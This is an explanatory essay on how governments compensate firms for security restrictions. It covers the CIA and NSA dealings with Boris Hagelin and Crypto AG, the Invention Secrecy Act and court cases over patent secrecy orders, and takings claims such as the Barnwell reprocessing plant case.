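The Allies paid SKF to hold back bearings for five months. In 1951 American codebreakers wanted a longer commitment from another Swedish manufacturer, Boris Hagelin, to sell his best cipher machines only to countries they approved. Hagelin was willing, but the American government took nine years to agree to pay him. Ten years later, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought his company.

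### The machine and its maker

Hagelin, an engineer born in Russia, had made a fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of the M-209, a hand-cranked cipher machine. According to *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller's (2020) investigation for the Washington Post, a typewriter company in New York State built about 140,000 of them. Hagelin's business suffered after the war. He sold only 54 machines in 1947, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, and dealers were soon offering army-surplus M-209s for as little as $2 each.

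An M-209 enciphers a message with six wheels that each advance one step per letter. That regularity helped codebreakers. In Hagelin's new model, the CX-52, the wheels moved by irregular amounts. Early in 1951 he sent a prototype of the mechanism to the Armed Forces Security Agency, which became the National Security Agency (NSA) the next year. The agency's codebreakers found that their existing methods didn't work against it. Hagelin was also developing attachments that enciphered messages with a tape of random characters. Nobody can break such a message if the tape is truly random and the sender never reuses it.

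The Soviet Union had its own ciphers, which the Americans could not read. The Americans were more worried about losing access to the messages of the many other governments that used older Hagelin machines, which they could read.

The United States could not forbid the sales, because Hagelin's factory was in Stockholm. Sweden could, but he was already moving his business to Switzerland. According to a draft NSA history of the firm, he moved his development work to Zug in 1948 because a Swedish law let the government appropriate inventions it needed for defence. Swedish intelligence had also objected to sales to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt. He opened a new company, Crypto AG, in Zug in 1952.

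William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's since 1937, once asked him why he did not move his business to the United States. Hagelin supposed that the country "could and would bind me with restrictions", according to Friedman's *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (1955). Because he kept the business abroad, the Americans had to rely on money, friendship and the surplus M-209s, which they could keep off the market as a favour or release as a punishment.

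### The $700,000 proposal

By May 1951 the CIA and Stuart Hedden, Hagelin's representative in the United States, had drafted an agreement. Hagelin would go on selling breakable machines to anyone, while the CIA would control sales of the CX-52. He would receive $700,000 and pass on information about his customers. The government would also use its "best efforts" to stop the sale of surplus M-209s, as was already its policy.

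According to *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), Hedden had negotiated the $700,000 and was to keep $250,000 of it. He became the CIA's inspector general the following year. The $700,000 was a large sum for such a small company, which the CIA considered buying outright for $2 million in 1959.

Friedman set out the case for and against the deal in a report of 22 May, now filed with Stone's *Hagelin machines, study of* (1951). He thought the agency's director, Rear Admiral Earl Stone, should call it a gamble but a worthwhile one. The main financial risk was that another company would begin to sell good cipher machines, making the $700,000 a poor investment. Friedman considered this unlikely within a few years, because Hagelin had a long head start and the market was small.

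Officials also disagreed about when to pay. Stone had wanted equal annual instalments, which would have let the government stop paying if Hagelin broke his word. The CIA thought instalments unnecessary and undesirable. Friedman did not press the point because he believed that Hagelin, though "a good trader", would carry out any agreement in good faith.

The committee that oversaw the agency declined to endorse the deal in April, when several members doubted that spending $700,000 was wise. It refused again in June, although Friedman warned that "we will be blind within a few years".

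On 2 July Stone ordered a plan for a bigger effort against Hagelin machines, with estimates of the extra staff, equipment, space and money it would need. Officials could have used these estimates before they voted, since paying Hagelin $700,000 made sense only if more codebreakers could not do the job for less.

Hagelin went back to Sweden and behaved as if the deal had gone through. He kept reporting on his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. His loyalty weakened his bargaining position, because the government was already getting much of what it had declined to buy.

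### The secrecy order on the patent

After refusing to pay Hagelin, the Americans tried to compel him. He had applied for a US patent on the new mechanism in October 1950. On 14 September 1951, at the agency's request, the Patent Office placed a secrecy order on the application, which forbade him to disclose the invention and held back the patent. The codebreaker Frank Rowlett defended the order in a memo that November, saying he wanted the design kept off the world market "as long as possible" because it would defeat the techniques then in use (Rowlett's *Information you requested re Application for Patent SN 188,546, Hagelin* (1951)).

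The order came too late to do this, because Hagelin had filed applications in other countries before he heard of it. "I just dont know what to do about it," he wrote to Friedman. In a memo of 19 March 1952, included in the Armed Forces Security Agency's *Release of Hagelin U.S. Patent Application 188,546*, Friedman counted ten countries where Hagelin had filed and explained why the order could only do harm.

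If Hagelin obeyed the secrecy order, he would have to abandon his foreign patent applications. He could then sue the United States under the law that entitles inventors to compensation for secrecy orders. Friedman thought the claims might run "into millions of dollars", though others have found this right hard to use. If Hagelin gave up the American application instead, he could sell the machine everywhere else, and the United States would have made an enemy of him without gaining secrecy or delay.

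The office responsible for American communications security withdrew its request for the order on 27 March. It is hard to tell how much the threat of a lawsuit mattered. The office said it did so because it no longer planned to use the invention in American machines. It was also less convinced than Friedman of Hagelin's value as a source, and complained that his reputation as an American protégé damaged national prestige.

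### Compensation and the list of targets

British codebreakers revived the question in June 1953 by calling for quick action on Hagelin's machines. On 5 December Hagelin and Friedman met General Ralph Canine, the first director of the NSA, and the three agreed on terms. The NSA would give Hagelin a list of countries to which he must not sell the CX-52 or machines using random tapes. He would report on his customers and receive compensation for lost sales. The United States would have the first right to buy his company if he sold it.

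The form of payment was still undecided. Canine suggested giving Hagelin either surplus M-209s, which he could resell, or an annual lump sum. Hagelin disliked the lump sum because he did not want to take money for doing nothing.

Two days later the board that supervised American codebreaking rejected the deal. Some members thought the NSA should not encourage sales to NATO countries, as the plan required. Others objected to giving Hagelin, a foreigner without a security clearance, the list of forbidden customers. The NSA wanted to keep secure machines from the countries whose messages it was reading, so the list would reveal its targets, which were among its most sensitive secrets.

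Officials could have avoided part of this problem by naming the approved customers instead. As Miller describes the 1951 proposal, countries on the American list could buy the best machines and all others would get weaker ones. Such a list reveals less about any one country, since the NSA might leave a country off for many reasons. But it costs the seller more, because he must also turn away harmless customers who are not on it.

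Although the board had rejected the terms, Hagelin agreed in January 1954 to an informal six-month understanding while the Americans prepared a better offer. He got some help in return. In September 1953 the NSA had blocked a French request for 350 M-209s for the war in Indochina, because supplying them might upset the talks with Hagelin. It allowed the sale the following January, after he consented.

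### The unpaid agreement of 1955

The better offer took more than a year and included no money. Friedman presented it at Hagelin's home in Zug in late February 1955. Hagelin would withhold his most secure machines from the forbidden countries, and in exchange the NSA would tell NATO that the CX-52 was secure if properly used and would write the instructions for using it.

Friedman told Hagelin that the Americans respected his "disinclination to be paid money for not doing something". Hagelin accepted at once and preferred to have nothing in writing. He was grateful for favours to his family, including a job for his wife's cousin in Friedman's organisation, but he also cared about money. During the same visit he said he would like help with the cost of his new factory, as he might otherwise have to sell some of his stocks and bonds. Friedman made no comment. Hagelin seems to have objected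 to a payment that looked like money for doing nothing, and he might have welcomed a loan or a large order.

NATO approval would have been valuable. The Italian defence department was delaying an order until NATO decided, and Hagelin told Friedman that an endorsement would encourage the Italians to buy. Belgium's armed forces had already ordered more than 200 CX-52s.

He was also giving up business. Egypt was negotiating for 50 machines, and Hagelin offered it only the weaker C-52. "We just stopped talking about the CX," he said. Syria had recently bought 50 of a still older model, some of which he had found in the basement in Stockholm. When Friedman suggested treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite, Hagelin agreed immediately.

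The SKF agreement had at least defined which losses the Allies would cover. Hagelin had no written terms for what would happen if NATO approval never came, and no sum to fall back on.

### Why the bargain failed

Friedman had a heart attack five weeks later, and the agreement lost its main defender. NATO was adopting an American cipher machine, the KL-7. Friedman's successor, Lawrence Shinn, wrote to ask Hagelin to stop telling customers that NATO approval was coming. The NSA's codebreaking staff again refused to hand over a list of targets. Shinn visited Hagelin late in 1955 to apologise, and Hagelin took it well.

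Hagelin had less patience with Siemens, the German electrical company, which had become the kind of competitor Friedman had thought unlikely in 1951. Siemens and Hagelin's firm, Crypto AG, had signed a contract dividing the world market for machines that enciphered teleprinter messages. Crypto AG got Egypt and India, and Siemens got Yugoslavia. The West German government then allowed Siemens to sell its random-tape equipment to any country outside the Soviet bloc. In 1957 Hagelin told Friedman that Siemens had already sold some to Yugoslavia and probably to Egypt and India. If he was right about Egypt and India, Siemens was supplying secure equipment to two countries that the contract reserved for Crypto AG but where the Americans would not let Hagelin sell it.

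CX-52s were piling up in Hagelin's warehouse by then. Reuvers and Simons write that he began to sell them covertly to denied countries in early 1956, and that by late 1957 he had sold 347 in Asia and the Middle East. That was about five months' production at the Stockholm factory's 1955 capacity of 60 to 80 machines a month. He also sold to Latin America, and the NSA could not complain about those sales without admitting that it was reading Latin American messages.

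Miller, by contrast, says the Americans took years to fulfil their side of the deal, but that Hagelin "abided by the agreement from the outset".

Miller relied mainly on a secret history that CIA historians completed in 2004 and a secret oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. He also interviewed former officials and employees. Reuvers and Simons, who run Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, started from Friedman's letters and reports, which the NSA released in 2014 with many passages blacked out. They later advised the journalists who investigated the secret histories, and revised their account in 2020. They do not cite a particular document for the 347 sales, and Crypto Museum elsewhere dates Hagelin's decision to 1957.

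The two accounts agree that Hagelin kept his promises without payment in the early years. For 1956 and 1957, Reuvers and Simons are more convincing because they give a number, the regions and a motive, while Miller covers the whole decade in one sentence. Miller himself warns that the secret histories reflect the views of the people who ran the operation, and those people had little reason to dwell on a lapse that came before their success. Other evidence suggests that the agreement was under strain. The National Security Archive (2020), which publishes declassified documents, describes Hagelin in 1957 as increasingly unhappy with the restrictions and considering selling his business to Siemens. The University of Warwick attributes the agreement's limited success to his frustration and to the NSA's reluctance to share information.

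French officials handled Hagelin better. They too wanted him to refuse certain customers and admitted that they could not force him, but they also ordered about $250,000 worth of machines for their own forces and foreign ministry. Hagelin joked to Friedman that the French bought in quantity, "not just one or two like the US". The order gave him a reason to keep the French happy and gave France machines it could use.

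### The 1960 retainer

The NSA gave up on Hagelin in May 1958 and passed its files to the CIA. The CIA first planned to buy Crypto AG for $2 million, but in 1959 accountants valued the company at less than that and the NSA would not consent. On 10 November 1960 the CIA and Hagelin instead signed a licensing agreement, the first written and paid version of the bargain Friedman had proposed nine years earlier.

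Accounts of the price differ:

| Payment | Miller | Crypto Museum |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | $855,000 | $600,000 for lost sales |
| Annual fee | $70,000 as a retainer | $75,000 for consultancy |
| Promoting sales | $10,000 payments for marketing | $10,000 a year from 1963 for sales that might be unprofitable |

The CIA also paid Hagelin extra compensation in four instalments after it tightened the restrictions in 1963. Miller may have included this in his figure for the lump sum, which would explain some of the difference. By Miller's figures, the CIA spent about $1.5 million on the lump sum and retainer before it bought the company in 1970.

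The agreement ran for at least five years and then renewed automatically each year. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart attached to the agreement set out the rules for everyone else. The Americans had finally given him the information he needed to keep his promise. When the NSA admitted in 1960 that it cared about Latin America, he stopped supplying secure machines there and persuaded Brazil to exchange some of the secure machines it had already bought for a model the NSA could break.

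A retainer deters cheating better than a single payment because the firm stands to lose next year's money. The effect was fairly weak in this agreement because the retainer came to $350,000 over the first five years, less than a third of the total, if Miller's figures are right. Calling it a consultancy fee probably also helped, since Hagelin could tell himself he was being paid for doing something.

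The paid agreement held much better than the unpaid one. By 1969 Argentina was the only customer with a machine the NSA could not attack, according to Crypto Museum. The payments were not the only reason, because Hagelin now also had clear rules and a growing business. Crypto AG's sales rose sharply after 1960, and by 1966 it had moved into a new building with 180 employees. It may still have lost orders because of the restrictions, but neither account suggests that it had to prove those losses. The compensation may therefore have exceeded them.

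### From restraint to ownership

The marketing money was the first sign that the CIA wanted Hagelin to do more than restrict his sales. A country that could not buy a secure machine from him might get one from Siemens. Selling it a weak machine could prevent this substitution, because a country that believed its machine was secure had no reason to look elsewhere.

American officials had long wanted to ask Hagelin to let them tamper with his products, but Friedman had stopped them because he thought Hagelin would feel it went too far. By the mid-1960s Friedman had lost his influence, and Hagelin needed help because electronics were replacing the gears and wheels he understood. The NSA redesigned the CX-52 so that its output looked more random but followed a pattern the agency could predict. Hagelin knew this and said nothing, while Crypto AG advertised the new version as more secure. The NSA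 then designed the inner workings of the company's first electronic machine, the H-460.

The CIA now depended on Hagelin, who was elderly and might sell the business or die. It did not trust his son Bo, who had expected to inherit the company. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy Crypto AG together with the West Germans, and Hagelin reported the offer to the CIA. In 1969 the West Germans invited the Americans to join them in buying the company, and the CIA agreed on condition that the West Germans exclude the French.

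In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly became equal owners of Hagelin's company. Hagelin received 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, but Miller's figure of about $5.75 million better fits the exchange rate at the time, roughly 4.37 francs to the dollar.

Ownership was also financially attractive, since the CIA had paid a retainer every year but as an owner received half of any profit. Crypto AG's sales grew from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. The agencies used the company to sell rigged machines to much of the world, although the Soviet Union and China never bought any. At times in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. In *Operation Rubicon*, Dobson calls this probably one of the most successful operations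 of its kind.

Under the original deal, an expert could discover the weaknesses in the machines customers received, but under the new one the company deceived its customers and most of its own staff. In 1992, Iranian authorities arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the rigging, because they suspected that Crypto AG's machines contained a secret weakness. They held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million to free him, then dismissed him and asked him to repay the money.

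## Secret patents: a legal right to compensation that is hard to use

Congress had just strengthened the legal basis for such claims when Friedman warned in March 1952 that Hagelin might sue over his secrecy order. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law in February 1952, entitles inventors to compensation for the damage that secrecy orders cause them. An inventor under an American secrecy order can ask a court for money, rather than having to bargain for it as SKF and Hagelin did. But inventors have usually lost these cases, most often because they could not prove that they would have sold anything.

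### How a secrecy order works

The patent office screens every application for material that might harm national security if published, using a list of 22 categories to decide which applications the defence agencies should see. The list includes batteries, gyroscopes, titanium alloys and efficient solar generators (Maune, 2012, *Patent Secrecy Orders*), so a company that never meant to sell to the military can receive a secrecy order. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order (Federal Register, 2025), even if the agency does not want the invention for itself.

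A secrecy order holds back the patent, as Hagelin's did, and bars the inventor from revealing the invention to anyone new without permission. The mildest of the three types of order works like an export control. It lets the inventor show the invention to American citizens and permanent residents for business purposes, and apply for patents in certain friendly countries. The strictest treats the application as classified information.

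An inventor who deliberately violates a secrecy order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, the Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then forfeits all claims against the United States based on the invention. An inventor who shows a secret invention to a possible buyer could therefore lose both the patent and the right to compensation.

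A peacetime order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it for as long as it thinks the national interest requires. Maune found that a few had lasted more than 40 years. The inventor can ask the Commissioner to lift the order and, if that fails, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, puts the number of secrecy orders in force at 6,543. Far fewer people than that might have a claim to compensation, because most orders cover inventions that the government paid for. Hansen counts only 18 new orders on private inventors in the 2025 fiscal year. In the five years before that, the annual number ranged from 0 to 29, while the total number of new orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024, according to *Invention Secrecy Activity*, for which the Federation of American Scientists obtains figures from the patent office.

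### What section 183 offers

The Act almost left out the right to compensation for secrecy itself. A 1917 law let inventors claim compensation only if they offered their inventions to the government and the government used them. A 1940 law also allowed officials to settle claims for damage from secrecy, but the first draft of the new Act again covered only government use. Young (2001) recounts in *Weiss v. United States* that the Defense Department and an association of aircraft makers asked Congress to cover the damage from secrecy too. Captain Robillard, who spoke for the department, admitted that this damage would be difficult to calculate but argued that this was no reason not to try. He added that the department had never received such a claim under the old law.

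Section 183 of the patent law now provides compensation for both the damage caused by secrecy and the government's use of the invention, and inventors can claim it in two ways.

Inventors can apply for compensation to the agency that asked for the secrecy order, once the patent office has told them that only the order is holding up their patent. If the two sides agree on a sum, the settlement is final. If they do not, the agency may pay at most 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. For example, if the agency values the damage at $1 million and the inventor wants $3 million, the agency may pay up to $750,000, and the inventor has to sue even for the other $250,000 that the agency thinks it owes. The cap does not apply to an agreed settlement, but it makes refusing the agency's offer more expensive. Maune wants Congress to remove the cap, which he thinks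 may amount to taking a quarter of the invention's value.

Inventors can instead wait for the patent and sue directly in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. The wait may be long, because the patent office cannot grant the patent until the agency lets the order end.

The physicist Otto Halpern tested whether an inventor could sue while a secrecy order was still in force. In 1941 he thought of a way to hide objects from radar, which he explained to the government's wartime research office. He applied for a patent in March 1945 and received a secrecy order that May. Eleven years later, with the order still in force, he sued after the military departments refused to pay him. The government argued that he had to wait until it lifted the order, since a trial would expose military secrets.

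Waterman (1958), in *Halpern v. United States*, rejected this argument for the appeals court in New York. He wrote that the trial judge could hear the case behind closed doors and that, if this protected the secret, the government could not use the state secrets privilege to stop the case. Otherwise the right to compensation would exist only "at the mercy of government officials". The decision let Halpern explain his invention to a judge, but Waterman did not say how the judge should work out what customers would have paid for something they had never seen.

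### Constant's five claims

James Constant, a radar expert in California, brought the case that set the standard of proof. In September 1969 he applied for a patent on a system for identifying railway wagons, lorries and shipping containers. Each would carry a label made of small metal antennas in a coded pattern, which a radar could read through dirt or fog. The patent office issued a secrecy order in May 1970, although the government had already declassified the type of radar he used. It withdrew the order 15 months later, and he received his patent in September 1972.

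The government first argued that Constant had no claim because the order had ended before his patent was ready and so had not delayed it. In 1980 Judge Davis of the Court of Claims disagreed. The Act was meant to compensate every inventor who could prove damage from an order, and an order can ruin a business without delaying a patent. But Davis warned that Constant would need "real concrete evidence of damage", a phrase from the congressional hearings on the Act.

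Constant could not provide it. He was the only witness at his trial in October 1981, and Seto dismissed the case, *Constant v. United States*, the following year. Constant's claims totaled about $232,000, not counting two for which he never gave a figure.

| What Constant claimed for | Amount | Why Seto rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on studies and systems he did not sell | $165,523 | No customer testified or wrote that it would have bought them. |
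| Time and legal fees spent fighting the order | $4,705 | The Act does not cover them. |
| His company's losses from 1970 to 1977 | $62,184 | They included the costs of at least 30 unrelated patent applications, and the order had not caused them. |
| Loss of the right to compete | No figure | This was the first claim under another name. |
| Delay in applying for foreign patents | No figure | The delay was real, but he showed no harm from it. |

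Most of the first claim would have failed even without the secrecy order, so secrecy does not fully explain the lack of evidence. Constant wanted $105,023 for studies he had proposed to companies and federal agencies, but a permit issued with the order let him show the invention to any federal official. The Department of Transportation reviewed his proposal and rejected it on technical grounds. He wanted the rest for sales to the Port of New York Authority, which invited him to a demonstration after the order had ended. He had no working prototype by the deadline, nearly seven months after the order ended.

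The railways had chosen an optical labelling system from Sylvania in 1967, and 92 per cent of the freight wagons in a July 1971 sample carried its labels. Bank of America took four days to reject Constant's request for a $75,000 loan and did not mention the order. In his May 1970 petition against the order, he told the patent office that he had commitments for $1.5 million in financing and expected $5 million a year in business by 1976. Seto found that, by the time of the trial, no market for such systems had developed beyond the railways' purchase from Sylvania.

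One piece of evidence did connect the order to a lost opportunity. The railways' trade association returned Constant's proposal for a study six days after he told it about the order, and gave the order as its reason. Seto replied that nothing except Constant's own testimony suggested that the association would have paid for the study. An inventor therefore has to prove both that the order ended the talks and that the talks would otherwise have led to a sale. A letter from the customer may prove that the order ended the talks, but few customers will have written down whether they would have bought something they had only begun to consider.

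Seto was less fair in faulting Constant for never applying for a permit to show the invention to companies. Davis had already decided in 1980 that Constant's petition to lift the order served the same purpose, since it explained why he needed to talk to customers. The order lasted 15 months, and the patent office took almost 11 of them to refuse that petition.

The claim for the right to compete was also more reasonable than it looks in the table. A chance of making a sale is worth something even if the sale would probably have fallen through. A 10 per cent chance of earning $1 million is worth about $100,000 to a firm that can afford the risk, and an order that removes the chance destroys that value. A court that requires proof that the sale would have happened will award nothing for this loss. However, Constant gave Seto no figures for estimating the chances of a sale, and on the evidence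 they were poor, so Constant would probably have lost even under a much easier standard of proof.

### Weiss and Linick

Richard Weiss tried another way to value the lost chance. He had invented "smart wing skins", which used optical fibres to measure the forces on an aircraft's wing. The Air Force kept his patent application under secrecy orders from 1990 until the patent office lifted them in 1996. Weiss argued that the government had in effect taken an exclusive option on his technology, and that companies regularly pay for such options. To help value the option, he asked to see what the government had spent on analysing the invention.

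Young refused. Weiss was under the mildest type of order and could have offered the invention to American companies the whole time, so the government's supposed option was not exclusive. His claim depended on what he would have done without the order, and the evidence for that would be in his own files. He had never licensed the patent and could not name a single possible customer. Young wrote that Weiss had shown he had a "bright idea" but not a "valuable idea". An appeals court upheld the decision in 2002.

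The order did limit Weiss abroad, but he had not used his permission to apply for patents in 17 other countries. The order stated that anyone using the permission gave up claims for loss due to secrecy, and he took this to mean his claim against the United States. By the time of the lawsuit, both sides agreed that it meant only claims against the foreign governments. Young accepted that the wording might have deterred Weiss from applying but found no evidence that it had cost him anything.

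Unlike Constant and Weiss, James Linick had a record of selling similar inventions. He designed systems for correcting the course of shells in flight. In 1995 Bofors, the Swedish arms maker, agreed to pay him $2 million for two patents, and in 1997 it took over another of his patent applications. In February 2002 he applied for a patent on a version he considered better, and the Army had a secrecy order placed on it that August. Two related applications received secrecy orders in 2008. He asked for $2.5 million in compensation, based largely on what Bofors had agreed to pay.

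*Linick v. USA* (Wheeler, 2012) awarded Linick no compensation. Between 1997 and August 2002, he had been free to offer his newer technology to anyone, but nobody had shown serious interest. He or his lawyer had approached the Army and several arms companies in the United States and Germany. An Army expert disliked one design because it would throw pieces of heavy metal over the heads of friendly troops. A German company cancelled its second meeting with him and never contacted him again.

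This is good evidence, and better than anything in Constant's case, because it shows how the market responded when no order stood in the way. Wheeler's reasoning about the years after 2002 is weaker. Linick met Japanese officers in 2004 with only a business card, which he said put the colonel in a bad mood. Wheeler blamed the meeting's failure on the language barrier. He also noted that no foreign government had named the secrecy order as its reason for not buying. But a government is unlikely to give that reason if the inventor could not tell it enough to make it want the invention. Linick's own lawyer weakened that objection by testifying that Linick could still disclose the essential elements of his inventions.

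Linick had also written to the Chinese embassy. Wheeler pointed out that American export controls would have prevented a sale to China in any case. Any firm that makes military or dual-use technology could face the same problem, since it cannot blame a secrecy order for losing a sale that another law already prohibited.

Delay made matters worse for Linick. He applied to the Army for compensation in March 2008 and got no real answer until February 2011. By then he had sued, and his health was so poor that the court had let him record his testimony early.

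### The claims that courts did not decide

Alton Hornback, who invented a sensor for correcting aiming errors, lost on procedural grounds. The patent office kept his 1986 application secret from 1987 to 1999. A court dismissed an early lawsuit because he had not finished the agency's process first, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998. He later sued over the government's use of the invention before and after he received his patent in 2000. According to *Invention Secrecy Act Provides No Relief to Patent Owners for Government Use* (2010), a summary by the law firm Finnegan, the earlier litigation barred his claim for use before the patent. The appeals court held that section 183 did not cover use after the patent, because a patent owner has to sue over such use under a different law.

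Court decisions alone understate inventors' chances of compensation, because a claim that an agency settles usually produces no judgment. In *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), Braden counted only three Court of Claims precedents under the Act, none of which awarded the inventor any money. Agencies may have paid other inventors privately, particularly where the invention is still secret.

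Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic did get paid. They sued in Michigan in May 2014, seeking compensation for an Air Force secrecy order and challenging the Act as unconstitutional. In September 2015 the court dismissed their free-speech claim because the Air Force had lifted its orders by then, but it did not dismiss the whole case. That December the government agreed to pay them $63,000 to settle the case. The settlement is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* collection.

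A settlement of this kind is weak evidence of what the inventors lost. The government may have paid mainly to avoid the cost of a trial, and the inventors may have accepted because they knew how Constant, Weiss and Linick had fared. But it does show that an inventor can get some money without meeting a court's standard of proof.

### Valuing an invention without a market

Congress had already created a body that could value inventions by other means. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up a Patent Compensation Board, now part of the Department of Energy, to decide royalties and awards for nuclear inventions. The board also hears claims over secrecy orders that the department requested. The Secretary of Energy appoints its three members and can appoint them for a single case.

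Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Patent Compensation Board Regulations* (1981), the board has to consider the damage from the order and the government's use of the invention, as a court would. But it must also look at:

- how useful, new and important the invention is
- what it cost the owner to develop or acquire
- how much federal money went into it
- whether anyone has actually used it

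Engineers can judge the first of these even if there is no customer, and accounts can show the second and third. An inventor with no sales can therefore give the board evidence other than a forecast. But the regulations do not set a weight for each factor, so they do not guarantee payment to someone who cannot prove damage. The department also chooses the people who decide claims against it.

The board covers few secrecy orders. The Department of Energy asked for only 23 of the 674 new orders between 2020 and 2024, while the Navy asked for 367. An inventor with a Navy order has to apply to the Navy, which can value the claim however it likes.

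Maune proposes a compensation board for secrecy orders generally and a two-year deadline for agencies to answer claims. Both changes would have helped Linick, who waited nearly three years. Maune's proposal to abolish the requirement to prove actual damage is harder to defend, because the government would then have to pay for ideas that nobody wanted. People could also make money by filing patent applications that sounded alarming but had no commercial use.

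Development cost is a safer starting point because a firm can document it before its first sale, but it is a poor measure of the loss by itself. Constant had spent little on his invention when the order arrived, so he would have received only a small payment even if his idea was very good. A company that had spent heavily on a product with no buyers would receive far more than it lost because of the order.

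## A closed nuclear plant and a blocked phone network: what courts award

Inventors under secrecy orders can seek compensation under a statute written for them, but most American firms that lose sales to a security restriction can only seek it under the Fifth Amendment, by claiming that the government took their property. The owners of a nuclear plant in South Carolina claimed $500 million on that basis in 1983, but they lost. In 2023 the satellite company Ligado Networks sued for about $39 billion over radio frequencies that it says the Defense Department stopped it from using. By March 2026 no court had settled whether Ligado owned anything the government could take.

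### The takings test

A firm that claims a taking must show that what it lost was property. A lost customer or a hoped-for sale usually does not count, as in the *Omnia* steel case. The firm must also accept, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that officials acted within their powers. If it thinks they broke the law, it has to challenge their decision separately, and winning usually leads to a new decision rather than money.

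The government generally has to pay if it occupies or seizes the property. If it only restricts what the owner can do, judges weigh three factors:

- Economic impact: how much value the restriction destroyed. Judges look at the uses that remain, so losing the most profitable one is not enough.
- Reasonable investment-backed expectations: whether the owner spent money in the reasonable belief that the government would allow the use. An owner who invested when the restriction was already law has a weak case.
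- Character of the government action: whether the government took something for itself or prevented the owner from causing harm. For example, the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government had not taken the gold mines it closed during the Second World War, since it never occupied or used them.

The Supreme Court has said that it has no "set formula" for combining these factors. Judge Yannello of the Claims Court quoted that remark in his decision in the South Carolina case, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*. In practice, a firm's expectations often matter most. A firm can lose nearly everything it invested and still receive no compensation if it should have foreseen the risk.

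### A private plant that officials wanted

Spent fuel from nuclear power stations still contains uranium and plutonium. A reprocessing plant separates them from the radioactive waste so that utilities can use them again. But separated plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons.

From the 1950s, federal officials urged private companies to build reprocessing plants. They gave one of the companies behind Allied-General Nuclear Services a five-year contract to run a government facility in Idaho, partly so it could learn the business. They suggested partners for the venture and released government land near Barnwell, South Carolina, for the plant. In April 1976 they agreed to lend the company uranium oxide for the start-up. This is Allied-General's account, but the government accepted it for the purposes of the case.

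Allied-General received a construction permit in December 1970 and began building two months later. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it needed a separate licence to operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (or its predecessor) had to refuse one if operation would be "inimical to the common defense and security". When new environmental rules threatened to interrupt construction in 1971, the company asked to continue, and the regulator let it do so at its own risk.

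A different risk, the spread of nuclear weapons, stopped the plant. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reprocessing plant, and French and West German companies were soon negotiating to sell reprocessing technology to Pakistan and Brazil. President Carter announced in April 1977 that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely. In December the Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings for plants like Barnwell, explaining the following May that the country could not credibly ask others to give up reprocessing while continuing it at home. About 300 people worked at the site when Carter made his announcement, according to GlobeSt's *abandoned nuclear site gets new life* (2000).

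### The investment and the research contracts

Allied-General had invested about $250 million by the time of Carter's decision or soon after. GlobeSt puts the plant's cost at $360 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, valued it at about $500 million in *Status and Commercial Potential of the Barnwell Nuclear Fuel Plant* (1984). Allied-General claimed the same amount, so its lawsuit was mainly an attempt to recover the value of the plant, not lost profits.

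After 1977 the government paid for research at Barnwell on storing spent fuel, guarding nuclear material and finding other fuel cycles. Yannello put the total at about $100 million over six years, while GAO counted about $89 million, including maintenance. Officials would probably have spent much less there if the plant had been operating commercially, so some of this money resembles compensation. But no one based the amount on the company's losses, and Allied-General made no profit from the plant. Allied-General also discussed selling the plant to the government, which would have stored spent fuel there. The Reagan administration decided against the purchase in 1981, and the plant closed for good at the end of 1983.

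Carter's decision probably did not cause the whole loss. President Reagan lifted the ban in October 1981, but Allied-General did not ask the Commission to resume work on its licence. Stucker (1982) quoted Gerald Brubaker, a congressional aide, who expected no commercial reprocessing without federal subsidies or a federal takeover. GAO found no fundamental obstacle to running the plant but estimated that the extra buildings and modifications it needed would cost $700 million. The Department of Energy was more optimistic and described the plant in 1983 as capable of commercial operation. The courts never had to settle this disagreement because the case ended before anyone valued the company's loss.

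### Why the owners lost

Yannello ruled that Allied-General had sued too early, because the Commission had stopped considering the licence but had never refused it. This rule can be hard on firms, since a delay can do as much damage as a refusal. But in 1979 an appeals court had warned the Commission that it could not put off a decision indefinitely, and Allied-General never used that ruling to demand one. When the Commission asked in 1980 whether to restart the proceedings, the company asked only for more time. It was then trying to sell the plant to the government.

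Yannello added that the claim would have failed anyway, because Allied-General had built the plant under a law that made security a condition of the licence. He compared the company to makers of artificial sweeteners, who profit while regulators consider their products safe and bear the loss if a sweetener turns out to cause cancer.

The comparison is not very convincing, because regulators withdraw a sweetener when it may harm the people who eat it, and nobody had found that the Barnwell plant itself was dangerous. For the purposes of the case, both sides agreed that the government had given up commercial reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in international talks. The government also kept its own reprocessing plant running at the neighbouring Savannah River site. Allied-General was therefore bearing the cost of a diplomatic policy meant to benefit everyone, and that is a good argument for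 sharing the cost.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, ruled against Allied-General in February 1988. It gave two independent reasons, according to the *Brief For The United States In Opposition*, which the Justice Department filed when the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

One reason was public safety. The judges held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and Carter had regarded reprocessing at Barnwell as a threat to the country's defence. Under this reasoning, almost any firm that gave up sales for security reasons would lose its claim, since every such restriction is meant to prevent a danger. The judges also relied heavily on Carter's beliefs, though his main concern was what foreign governments would do with their own plants.

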